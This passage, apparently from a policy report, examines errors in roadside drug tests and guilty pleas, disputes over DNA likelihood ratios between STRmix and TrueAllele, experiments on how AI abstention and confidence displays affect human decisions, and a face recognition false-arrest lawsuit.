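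It is unclear how Savannah chose its cases, and results from a prison test for synthetic cannabinoids reveal little about the accuracy of a roadside test for cocaine. A police force could measure how often its own positive tests are wrong by sending a random sample of them to a laboratory, including those from cases that ended in a plea.

### Guilty pleas before the laboratory result

The lab can correct a false positive fairly easily, because the powder can be tested again. But in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, ProPublica found 212 people who had pleaded guilty to drug offences before the lab found no controlled substance. Of these, 93% received jail or prison sentences. The ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty before lab tests* gives a larger number, probably because it includes people who had a different drug from the one in the charge.

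Many innocent people in Harris County have pleaded guilty, although the kit's inventor told ProPublica that an innocent person is "probably not going to plead". Someone who cannot pay bail may have to choose between pleading guilty to go home soon and waiting weeks in jail for the laboratory result. Cody Gregg, a homeless man in Oklahoma City, could not pay his $50,000 bail and pleaded guilty to trafficking cocaine. He received a 15-year sentence before the laboratory found that his white powder contained no drug. He said it was powdered milk from a food pantry.

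The 212 people pleaded guilty an average of four days after their arrest, compared with 22 days for people who really had drugs. An innocent person who waited 22 days might have gone free when the laboratory result came back, and would then not be among the 212, so the difference does not show that innocent people plead faster.

All 18 prosecutors' offices surveyed by Miller and colleagues require a laboratory test before a trial. But about 95% of criminal cases end without a trial, and 16 of the 18 offices accept guilty pleas before the test. A laboratory may then never test the sample, since 46% of American drug laboratories said they do not analyse samples once the defendant has pleaded guilty.

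Harris County found its errors because its laboratories kept testing after defendants pleaded guilty, according to The Texas Tribune (2017). The county cleared 48 people in 2016, more than any other in the country. A county that stops testing after a plea would find none of these errors, so its record would look better than Harris County's.

### Did the label change what police and prosecutors did?

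The warning on the packet did not prevent any of this. Like the "investigative lead only" label on face recognition results, it may have stopped some weak cases, but it lets people who save time and money by skipping the laboratory decide whether to confirm a result there. A clearer label would have made no difference at two police agencies in the survey, which had dropped the tests as an unnecessary expense because officers arrested and charged suspects whatever the result.

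A rule that requires confirmation doesn't depend on anyone remembering the label. In 2013, the district attorney in Travis County, Texas, stopped accepting drug pleas without a laboratory test after her office found a dozen false positives in six months. From February 2015, Harris County didn't offer plea deals to defendants facing jail until the laboratory had reported, according to BBC News' *Why Harris County, Texas, leads the US in exonerations*. Prosecutors in Portland, Oregon, didn't let guilty pleas for drug possession stand without confirmation, according to ProPublica.

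Nobody seems to have measured how many wrongful convictions these rules prevented. The Texas Tribune's *Fewer exonerations in Texas' Harris County drove national rate lower too* (2018) reports that the county's drug exonerations fell to 10 in 2017, but exonerations overturn old convictions, and the county was also nearing the end of its backlog. The main argument for the rules is that when a plea has to wait for the laboratory, a false positive from a roadside test can lead to a conviction only if the laboratory also makes a mistake.

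The rule can still leave an innocent person in jail. Police in Jacksonville arrested Kena'z Edwards over a bottle of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, that tested positive for cocaine. Prosecutors there sent samples to the laboratory only once a trial date was set, and Edwards, who could not pay a $178,000 bond, spent more than three months in jail. Mandatory confirmation therefore has to come with release, or at least a deadline for the laboratory. Miller and colleagues also suggest conditional pleas, which a defendant could withdraw if the laboratory found no drug. They would attach this condition automatically in every case, so that prosecutors could not offer a better deal to someone who gave up the test.

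The Colorado General Assembly (2025) found that people pleaded guilty partly to avoid a long wait in jail for laboratory results. A law that the governor signed on March 26, 2026, the first of its kind according to Complete Colorado (2026), requires police who use a colour test to issue a summons instead of arresting someone solely for misdemeanour drug possession. Before accepting a plea in most possession cases, a judge must tell the defendant that the tests have known error rates and that the defendant can plead not guilty and request a laboratory test (Colorado General Assembly, *Colorimetric Field Drug Tests in Drug Possessions*).

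The judge warns the defendant, who has the strongest reason to act on the warning, and the summons removes much of the pressure to plead guilty. But a laboratory tests the substance only if the defendant asks, and a defendant who wants the case over may not ask. The phrase "known error rates" is also misleading, because nobody knows the error rate in the field. A judge could instead say, "The roadside test can turn positive for lawful substances. No laboratory has checked yours." Colorado could judge whether the warning is enough by counting how many defendants request a laboratory test and by testing a random sample of the substances seized from the rest.

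### What a likelihood ratio says about a suspect

A laboratory can usually say with near certainty whether a powder is cocaine. It is often less certain whether a mixture contains a suspect's DNA. Laboratories examine about 20 places in the DNA, called loci, where people differ. A person has two variants at each locus, one from each parent, and the instrument shows them as peaks on a chart. A mixture of two people's DNA can produce up to four peaks at one locus. If the sample contains little DNA, real peaks may be missing and false ones may appear.

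Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele consider many combinations of DNA profiles that could have produced the peaks, and give more weight to those that fit better. They then report a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same evidence if someone else contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed. To find out how probable it is that he did, one also has to know the odds before the DNA test, called the prior odds:

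odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose police find a trace of DNA on the window of a burgled house. About 10,000 other people could have left it, and nothing else points to the suspect, so the prior odds that it is his are 1 to 10,000. If the likelihood ratio is 100,000, the odds after the test are 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance that the DNA is his. The table shows how much this probability depends on the other evidence.

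| Odds before the DNA test | Probability that the DNA is the suspect's, ratio of 1,000 | Probability that the DNA is the suspect's, ratio of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 to 100 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.999% |

People often misread a ratio of 100,000 as odds of 100,000 to 1 that the suspect is guilty. In the first row, that would put the chance that the DNA is someone else's at 0.001% instead of 9%. The reading would be right only if the odds before the test were even. William Thompson and Edward Schumann named this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987. It is most likely to seriously mislead a detective after a search of a large database, because there may be little other evidence linking the person to the crime, as with Robert Dillon.

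The odds in the table also concern only who left the DNA. A guest or a tradesman may have touched the window on another day. The ratio can also be far too high if the suspect's brother left the DNA, because it normally compares the suspect with an unrelated person.

### Two programs and one plastic bag

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal drug case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same DNA from a plastic bag. Both results favoured the defendant. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if he had not contributed DNA than if he had. TrueAllele's figure ranged from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

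The two results could lead to different decisions. Suppose other evidence had put the odds at 10 to 1 that his DNA was on the bag. The STRmix result would still leave a 29% chance that it was, while the TrueAllele result would leave a chance of less than one in 100,000.

Thompson had advised the prosecution, which wanted to keep the DNA evidence out. The court never ruled on whether to admit it. According to a commentary on Thompson's article (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2023), the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence, and the defendant accepted a plea deal. Mark Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, makes TrueAllele.

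Much of the gap came from the threshold for counting a peak. The laboratory had set STRmix to ignore peaks below 40 units, which left 24 peaks, while TrueAllele used 210 peaks. Both developers later reran STRmix with other settings. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), including STRmix co-developer John Buckleton, reply for STRmix in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*.

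| Analysis | Threshold | Contributors assumed | How many times more probable if he did not contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, as reported in the case | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 90 | 2 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 4.8 million |
| STRmix, rerun by Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 2 | 125,000 |
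| STRmix, rerun by Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| STRmix, rerun by Kalafut and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| TrueAllele, as reported in the case | No fixed threshold | 2 | 1.2 million to 16.7 million |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that the amount of data explains the whole difference. It clearly explains a lot, but lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 gave STRmix 16 more peaks and yet a weaker result. Thompson also blames differences between the two models and an improvised rule that TrueAllele applied at some loci. Perlin and colleagues reply that the rule came from a validation study.

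Kalafut and colleagues agree that the threshold matters but defend the higher one, because counting a false peak usually does more harm than missing a real one. They add that the programs did not really disagree, since both supported excluding the defendant. They found no sign of a third contributor, and say that assuming one without reason pushes the ratio towards 1, which would mean the evidence favours neither side.

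Disagreements this large are unusual. In a comparison on 48 mock samples, the two programs' conclusions (for, against or inconclusive) matched about 91% of the time. STRmix and a third program, EuroForMix, generally give ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other, according to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026). In this case the ratios differed by a factor of at least 50,000, which is a reason for caution with very faint samples.

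### Should a laboratory report more than one ratio?

Thompson recommends that analysts rerun the software with different thresholds, and with another contributor where possible, and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues strongly disagree, arguing that an analyst with a dozen ratios cannot tell from them which is best and might choose the one that suits whoever is paying. They compare the programs to two weather forecasters who disagree. The disagreement doesn't show which forecaster to believe, but their past records would.

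The reruns cannot show which ratio is right, but a detective or a lawyer should know that a ratio of 24 could have been 4, or several million, with different settings. To prevent anyone from picking favourable results, a laboratory could choose two or three settings in advance, run them in every case and report all the results.

Reporting only the lower end of a range can also mislead. STRmix gives a lower bound for the ratio, which is cautious when the ratio is above 1 because it understates the evidence against the suspect. When the ratio is below 1, as Thompson pointed out, the lower bound overstates the evidence in the suspect's favour. The 24 in this case was a lower bound. Kalafut and colleagues give the ratio as 0.11, probably the program's best estimate, or about 9 to 1 against his having contributed to the evidence. STRmix did not show users the upper bound, and its developers said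 they were considering adding it.

A laboratory can test a program's calibration, the equivalent of the forecasters' past records, with samples from known people. If the program's ratios are right, at most one in 1,000 people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. By definition, each result with such a ratio is at least 1,000 times as probable for a contributor as for a non-contributor. The total probability of these results is at most 1 for a contributor, so it is at most 1/1,000 for a non-contributor.

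Testing this is fairly easy, because a laboratory can compare one mixture with thousands of people who did not contribute to it. Ratios that favour a suspect are harder to test, because the laboratory needs many samples that the person did contribute to. Perlin and colleagues gave TrueAllele's result on the bag a false negative rate of one in 222 million. Nobody could prepare that many samples, so the figure must come from the program's own model and is only as reliable as that model.

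### "Inconclusive" in People v. Hillary

In the best-known dispute between the two programs, one result pointed towards the defendant, Nick Hillary, who was tried for the 2011 murder of 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Scrapings from the boy's fingernails contained about 100 times as much of his own DNA as of anyone else's. The state police laboratory could neither include nor exclude Hillary as a contributor and sent its data to Cybergenetics. Cybergenetics' results were "inconclusive", according to the judge's ruling, *Decision & Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (Catena, 2016).

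Prosecutors then sent the data to the institute in New Zealand that develops STRmix. The STRmix paper *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* gives a ratio of 526,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed DNA, with a lower bound of 335,000. Buckleton also reported a simpler statistic of 39 million, but warned that it overstated the evidence in cases like this.

The judge excluded both figures. The state police laboratory had never tested STRmix on its own samples, and Buckleton had to borrow settings from other laboratories. Without the DNA, there was no physical evidence against Hillary, and the judge acquitted him in September 2016.

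The threshold may explain this disagreement too. At the laboratory's setting of 50 units, 11 variants matched Hillary and none were left unexplained. According to Cybergenetics (2016), STRmix excludes him if the threshold is 30. PCAST (2017), a council of scientists that advised President Obama, concluded that published tests supported such software for up to three contributors if the suspect supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Hillary's supposed share was about 1%. Buckleton agreed with the council that more tests were needed. Perlin argued that it was mathematically impossible for his method to implicate an innocent person. This did not convince the council, because the calculation depends on assumptions about the peaks that could be wrong.

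People also described TrueAllele's result in different ways. In an email quoted by Kalafut and colleagues, Perlin reported "no statistical support for a match". He wrote that most runs counted against a match, although Hillary could have contributed a little DNA. The judge called the result inconclusive. A detective who read Perlin's email might have dropped Hillary as a suspect, while one who heard only "inconclusive" might have kept him.

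"Inconclusive" can mean that the sample was too poor to analyse, that the likelihood ratio was close to 1, or that repeated runs gave conflicting answers. The first two should not change the odds that the DNA is the suspect's. A detective who takes "could not be excluded" as mild evidence of guilt may be counting a poor sample against the suspect. The report should state which meaning applies and whether a better sample or another test could settle the question.

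In Hillary's case, the prosecution also kept looking for a more useful result after the first was inconclusive. In his first message to Buckleton, the prosecutor said the profile appeared consistent with the defendant. If investigators can keep trying programs until one gives an answer, the first program's inconclusive result protects nobody. A second opinion is reasonable, but the laboratory should choose the second program in advance, leave out the investigators' view of the suspect, and report both results together.

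### Words, numbers and the people who read them

Many laboratories translate likelihood ratios into words. On a scale common in American DNA laboratories, a ratio from 2 to 99 is "limited support", up to 9,999 "moderate", up to 999,999 "strong", and from a million "very strong". The same words describe support for exclusion, so the results for the plastic bag would be "limited" and "very strong". A ratio of 10,000 gets the same label as one of 900,000, while a tiny change near a million can change the label.

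Readers also misread the words. In experiments by the psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues, people who read that expert evidence gave weak support for guilt often became less convinced of guilt, apparently because they took weak support to mean that the evidence pointed the other way. Numbers caused less of this confusion. A detective who reads "limited support" could therefore drop a lead that the result had slightly strengthened.

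Professionals also misunderstand forensic reports. In a study published in 2020, van Straalen, de Poot and colleagues gave fingerprint reports to 269 people who work in criminal justice, including detectives, prosecutors and judges. The participants answered about a quarter of the questions about the conclusions incorrectly, and generally overestimated how well they had understood them. People who think they understand a ratio are unlikely to ask the laboratory to explain it.

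Current guidance leaves much of this to the expert. SWGDAM, which writes guidelines for American DNA laboratories, says that DNA software "is not intended to replace human interpretation". *When algorithms testify* (2026), a review of AI in DNA analysis, describes an analyst who oversees the important decisions and an expert who decides how to present the ratio in court. But most cases never reach a trial, so the expert may never explain the ratio to anyone, and a detective may have only the written report.

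The laboratory could do the arithmetic for the reader in that report. For the burgled window, the report might read, "If 10,000 other people could have left this DNA, there is about a 9% chance that it came from one of them. If other evidence already points to the suspect, the chance is much lower. The result does not show when or how the DNA got there." Estimating the prior odds is the job of investigators and courts, so the laboratory would only show what the ratio means under two or three assumptions. The detective could then see which assumption is closest to the case.

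## Experiments on showing people an AI's doubt

Developers who let a tool decline to answer usually assume that people will then do the task as well as they would have without the tool. Two experiments tested this assumption, one with wildlife photographs and one with hospital patients. In both, telling people that the AI had declined to answer changed their decisions, for the better in the wildlife experiment and partly for the worse in the hospital one.

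### Wildlife photographs that the AI left to people

Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take far more pictures than researchers can look through, and about 70% contain no animal. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for removing the empty ones. The AI scores each picture from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal. If the score falls between two limits, the system defers, meaning it leaves the picture to a person. The researchers set the limits so that the system deferred about 1% of pictures. The AI was right on 97.8% of the rest, but its best guess was right on only 57.7% of the deferred ones.

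The researchers then asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 deferred pictures contained an animal. They chose the pictures so that exactly half of the AI's guesses were right. Each participant saw 20 pictures with each of four displays.

| What participants saw with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| Only that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| Only the AI's guess | About 56% |
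| Both | About 59% |

(The last two figures were calculated from averages in the paper.) Participants did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had guessed. Bondi and colleagues think this message made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took to answer. Participants did not know that the AI had deferred on all 80 pictures, so without the message they may have mistaken hard pictures for easy ones.

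On pictures where the AI's guess was wrong, participants who saw only the guess were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% with the other displays. A correct guess raised accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points over no message, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

People and the AI tended to find the same pictures difficult, which explains the imbalance. Without seeing the AI's guess, participants already agreed with it on about 70% of the pictures it got right, so a correct guess could improve only the other 30% of answers. They agreed with it on about 45% of the pictures it got wrong, so a wrong guess could spoil the other 55%. Correct and wrong guesses each changed roughly one in six of the answers they could change, so wrong guesses did more harm because there were more good answers to spoil, not because participants were especially drawn to them.

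If those two effects stayed the same size, showing the guess would help on balance once it was right more than about 63% of the time (8.7 ÷ 13.8). The AI was right on only 57.7% of deferred pictures, so hiding the guess was sensible here. Showing the guess might be better for a fin app that is unsure between two species but right 80% of the time.

Bondi and colleagues warn that their results probably won't hold for other data, other uses of AI or more expert users. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures took the same test. The deferral message helped both, but the displays affected them slightly differently than they affected the main group.

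Even with the best display, participants were wrong on 38% of the pictures. When the AI's hidden guess was wrong, they were right about half the time. The volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti collection were individually right about 96% of the time. They were different people judging a much easier mix of pictures, but the gap suggests that someone's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor predictor of their accuracy on the cases an AI refers to them.

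### Withheld predictions and missed treatments

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on professionals. 259 clinicians read descriptions of real patients who had been hospitalised with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD), each with its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them. The clinicians worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100. For half of the clinicians, it withheld the scores likely to mislead them and displayed a message that it deferred to them.

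The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was one of those likely to mislead.

| | Clinicians alone | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores ended the overtreatment, but clinicians who saw no score for a condition still missed as many needed treatments as those who saw a wrong one. The remaining difference in overall accuracy (62% against 55%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

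Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition. To try to prevent this, the researchers had required clinicians to tick a box before starting, confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Another possibility is that the scores still on the screen drew clinicians' attention to the other conditions.

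Similar mistakes could happen with any tool that checks for several things at once. If a luggage scanner reports no shark fin and no seahorse but leaves out sea cucumbers, an officer may assume there are none and let the bag through. The screen should show "Sea cucumber: not assessed" and an instruction to look for one.

The experiment also made abstention look better than it would in real use. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld every wrong score and, to imitate an imperfect system, a few correct ones, about 11% of the total. A tool in the field would have to rely on its own confidence, so it would show some wrong answers and withhold more of the right ones.

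The results also varied with training, although the researchers did not test these differences for significance. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time than physicians, lost 18 percentage points of accuracy when they saw misleading scores and regained 13 when the AI withheld them. Physicians lost 10 and regained 2. This supports abstention in tools for people with little expertise, whom wrong answers seem to mislead most. But even when the AI abstained, both groups missed about 10 percentage points more of the needed treatments than they did without AI.

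When the AI withheld scores, the miss rate was 2 percentage points higher among clinicians who had used decision software before and 13 points higher among those who had not. Practice may teach people what a withheld score means. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, so experience with the software may not explain the difference.

### An adviser that sometimes has no advice

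An officer who sees "uncertain" several times a day may also start to treat the tool's other answers differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions. Like many enforcers, they never learned whether the advice was right. For some participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers then counted how often people changed their answer to follow the AI's advice on the last two decisions.

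Among the roughly quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, 53% followed the advice if their AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the others, slightly fewer followed the advice if the AI had sometimes abstained (68%, compared with 73%), but this difference could be chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less tiring with an AI that sometimes abstained, while the effort was the same for everyone else.

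How skilled people thought they were mattered, but their actual accuracy made no detectable difference. An inspector who is confident at identifying wood might therefore pay more attention to a scanner that sometimes declines to answer. When the scanner declines, a less confident inspector still has to identify the wood without its help.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so following it more often could do no harm. At a port, an inspector who has become more receptive to the tool's advice will also be more receptive to wrong names. The experiment cannot show whether abstention helps people tell sound advice from bad advice.

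### When the percentage is too high

Many tools display a confidence percentage with every answer instead of abstaining. The percentage helps only if it is roughly right or users can tell that it isn't. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants identified the city in a photograph, saw an AI's answer with a percentage, and could then change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group. In one group its confidence averaged 80%, and only 11 of the 42 people noticed that this was too high. The group adopted bad advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the group shown accurate percentages, and gained less from the AI's help.

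The researchers then repeated the experiment, but told participants during practice that the AI was overconfident and showed them which answers were right. This time 31 of 42 recognised the overconfidence. They followed less bad advice but also rejected more good advice, and their final results were no better. A notice on a timber scanner that its percentages run high would probably have a similar effect, so the agency should correct the percentages instead.

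With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. The participants had to say whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could not check the answer by looking, much like an inspector who knows no wood anatomy. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten of 50.

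Participants improved because they saw the correct answer after every trial. A timber inspector may wait days for a laboratory result or never receive one. To make up for this, an agency could collect 50 field scans with known answers for inspectors to practise on. The whole experiment took participants about nine minutes, but progress would probably be slower with a real scanner because Li and Steyvers made the AI's confidence unusually informative. Someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

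Some evidence supports stating doubt in words. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues found that first-person expressions of uncertainty could reduce overreliance on AI when people searched for information. But readers of forensic evidence understood numbers better than phrases such as "weak support". These findings come from different tasks, and neither shows which format would suit an officer. Whichever format the tool uses, the officer also needs to know what to do about the doubt.

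Another common suggestion is to have users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The city and finance experiments both did this, but neither compared it with showing the AI's answer first, so they do not show whether it helps. It would at least let an agency record how often the tool changed an officer's mind. But an officer who has no idea what the wood is can only guess, and may then become attached to that guess.

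### One name or several

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that get longer as the tool becomes less certain, with lists that always had three answers. The study had 450 participants across three tasks: naming objects, sorting comments by emotion and classifying names in sentences. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. People were more accurate with the lists that varied in length on all three tasks, and the advantage was largest when the list had only one answer.

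This is good evidence that people can use the length of a list as a sign of doubt. But on two of the three tasks, the AI's first choice alone was right more often than the people it was helping. On the emotion task, the AI alone would have scored 67%, while people who chose from its lists scored 59%. Participants could also judge these everyday tasks for themselves and saw the correct answer after each one. An inspector choosing between two unfamiliar rosewoods has neither advantage.

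*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) covers a harder case, in which the pictures differ from those the AI was built on. The researchers blurred pictures or covered them with artificial snow or frost, and asked 599 people to choose the object's name from 1,000 options. The table shows the results for the distorted pictures that were hardest for the AI.

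| Help from the AI | Accuracy, sets averaging 30 names | Accuracy, sets averaging 91 names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 52% |
| One name | 17% | 41% |
| Ten names | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 51% |

In both columns, people did worse with a single name than with no help. The sets helped a lot in the first column but not at all in the second, where someone would have had to read about 91 names. On distorted pictures that were easy for the AI, a single name worked best, with 90% accuracy compared with 80% for the sets. No single display was best throughout, so a tool would have to choose between them using its own uncertainty estimate, which is least reliable when the pictures are unfamiliar.

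The sets probably helped because a name can let people recognise what is in a blurred picture. Someone who reads "otter" may then see the otter, but an officer who doesn't know a shark species won't recognise its fin from the name.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the theory behind these sets does not define how a person should best use one. An agency can set a rule for this. If every species on the list requires a permit, as with the four hammerheads, officers need not choose among them. If only some do, the tool could name the feature or test that separates those from the rest.

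Lists may also be less helpful for some groups than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found in experiments that prediction sets helped people less when they were judging groups on which the AI was weaker, such as older people, and in some cases people did worse than with no help. Guaranteeing the same hit rate for every group made the differences larger. The obvious way for a fin app to protect rare species is to guarantee a hit rate for each species, but that would probably make the lists for rare species longer, and officers might find those lists the hardest to use.

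### Experiments with police and other officials

Few of these experiments involved anyone who can seize goods or make an arrest. Airport screeners are an exception, but the studies of them concern alarms, and screeners can often recognise a weapon themselves.

The strongest experiment is in *Just like I thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in which 124 Dutch police officers chose where to wait for a fleeing suspect. The officers mainly trusted AI advice that matched their own judgement, and explaining the reasons for the advice made no difference. But they knew their work well enough to have an intuition about escape routes. An officer who has no idea which species a fin came from might react quite differently.

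Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, came closer to testing a display of doubt. Their mock AI predicted where crime would occur. Some participants read an explanation that included a confidence percentage and possible reasons for the remaining doubt, while others saw the same information as graphics or in both forms. No version helped people trust the AI when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong. Combining text and graphics raised the police participants' trust without improving their decisions. But serving officers had been hesitant to take part, and the only police participants were 12 retired officers spread over four versions. The result is therefore very weak evidence about police in general.

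In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested 1,345 civil servants and found no automation bias, which suggests that officials don't automatically follow software's advice. They ran the study shortly after a Dutch scandal in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, which may have made the participants unusually wary.

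The two police experiments include a total of 136 serving or retired officers. The officers did not have to identify anything in either experiment, and the AI never declined to answer. Any claim about how a customs officer will react to "uncertain" therefore rests mostly on studies of clinicians and people recruited online. A port could test officers' reactions fairly cheaply by randomly varying the message between shipments, sending every sample to a laboratory, and comparing what inspectors did with lawful and illegal goods.

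### Why an abstention needs a next step

When the tool declines to name the wood, the inspector still has to release, hold or seize the plank, and has one less basis for deciding.

Handing the case to a person improves accuracy only if that person does better on the deferred cases than the tool would have. Let d be the share of cases the tool defers, H the person's accuracy on those cases and M the accuracy of the tool's own best guess. The overall gain in accuracy from deferring is

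d × (H − M).

If H is lower than M, deferring makes things worse, however accurately the tool reported its doubt. For example, suppose a scanner gives no verdict on 100 planks, of which 80 are legal and 20 are illegal. Its best guess would have been right 58% of the time, as in the Serengeti study, and a laboratory would be right 95% of the time.

| What happens to the 100 planks | Lawful planks seized | Illegal planks released |
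|---|---|---|
| The inspector follows the scanner's guess | 34 | 8 |
| The inspector tosses a coin | 40 | 10 |
| The inspector releases everything | 0 | 20 |
| The inspector seizes everything | 80 | 0 |
| A laboratory decides | 4 | 1 |

When the scanner gives no answer, an inspector who cannot identify wood can only guess, always release the goods, or always seize them. Guessing is worse than following the scanner. Under either fixed rule, the same side bears every mistake, and the inspector may adopt one without noticing that there was a choice. The missed treatments in the hospital experiment suggest that people are more likely to do nothing when an AI gives no answer, which at a port means releasing the goods. The Dutch police result suggests that an officer who already suspects the importer may seize them instead.

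The message should therefore name the next step, and whoever takes that step must be competent to do it. Sometimes that person is the inspector, who can sand the plank and take another picture, or a customs officer, who can open a bag. When those steps run out, the case needs someone who can make the identification. "Uncertain" could then be replaced with "The scanner cannot identify this wood. Hold the shipment and send a sample to the national laboratory. If there is no result in ten days, call your supervisor."

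The agency should also test each recipient's competence by sending some deferred specimens whose identity it already knows. The American laboratories that took a test in 2019 named the correct genus for only about half of the exotic woods they attempted, and deferred cases are likely to be harder than average. The agency should tell the recipient that the scanner deferred but withhold the scanner's guess, at least at first, since this worked best in the Serengeti study. With faces, a better-qualified examiner may not be enough if the picture is poor, so the case should go to an investigator who can check where the suspect was.

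The weakest part of this argument is the claim about what untrained enforcers do when a tool gives no answer, because no experiment described here tested it. Some might ask a colleague or call a laboratory without being told to. But naming the next step adds only a line of text, and if enforcers would not take that step unprompted, leaving it out could cause an owner to lose the shipment.

### Delay, cost and laboratories out of reach

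The person named to review an AI's output may not have time to check it, and approval without checking is not a safeguard. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports on British workshops about police uses of AI, including software that reviews body-camera footage. One suggested safeguard was to have people check samples of the footage, but participants worried that supervisors would lack the resources to do this properly and would rely on the AI instead.

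The number of abstentions therefore has to match what the people checking them can handle. In the Serengeti project, deferring 1% of pictures would leave people about 1,000 to check each month instead of 109,000, which would cut the work from about 302 hours to at most three. Identifying wood takes much longer. If a port scanned 100 planks a day, 250 days a year, and the scanner abstained on a fifth of them, the port would refer 5,000 samples a year. The 13 American experts who gave details in the 2019 survey identified about 830 a year between them.

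Long delays build up even when a laboratory receives only slightly more samples than it can test. If it can test 20 samples a week and receives 25, then after 20 weeks 100 samples are waiting, and the next one will take about five weeks longer than it would without the backlog. Importers of lawful wood pay for that delay in storage and lost sales. The agency can pay for more tests, or it can refer only the cases where a mistake would do the most harm and set a default for the others. Letting the scanner answer more often would also shorten the queue, but it would misidentify more wood.

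Some posts have no laboratory or expert within reach. UNODC suggests sending close-up photographs to a distant wood anatomist, which would help where there is a phone signal and someone has agreed to answer. Where there is nobody, letting the tool abstain only if a competent person can take over would rule out abstention where the tool's mistakes are hardest to catch. That would be counterproductive, because a scanner that reports doubt can still prevent a seizure based on a bad guess.

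In that situation the agency should decide in advance what an abstention means, so that the officer on duty does not have to. For most timber, a reasonable default would be to release the shipment but keep a small wood sample and a copy of the papers. If a laboratory tests the samples later, the agency will learn how much illegal wood it is releasing under this default and which importers to inspect next time. It cannot get the released wood back, so for very valuable or highly endangered species it may prefer to hold the shipment briefly.

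Smugglers can also exploit a known default. If "uncertain" always leads to release, they will learn to ship wood that the scanner cannot read, perhaps by leaving the ends rough or coating them with dirt. Inspectors should therefore prepare the surface and scan it again before applying the default. The agency should also hold a random share of the shipments that still scan as uncertain and test them, even if the samples have to be sent a long way.

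## Legal limits on acting on a match alone

An officer who ignores an agency's rule on how to act on uncertain identifications may face little more than a reprimand, but courts and legislatures can impose heavier consequences. In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that Alain Vizcay Osorio could sue the detective who had him arrested after a false face recognition match.

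### Osorio v. Kilmer

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) summarises what Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, alleges happened next. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. It returned an old booking photo of Osorio and the Facebook profile of a different man, so at least one result was wrong. Kilmer chose Osorio and applied for a warrant without doing anything more to confirm the match. He wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" but did not mention face recognition.

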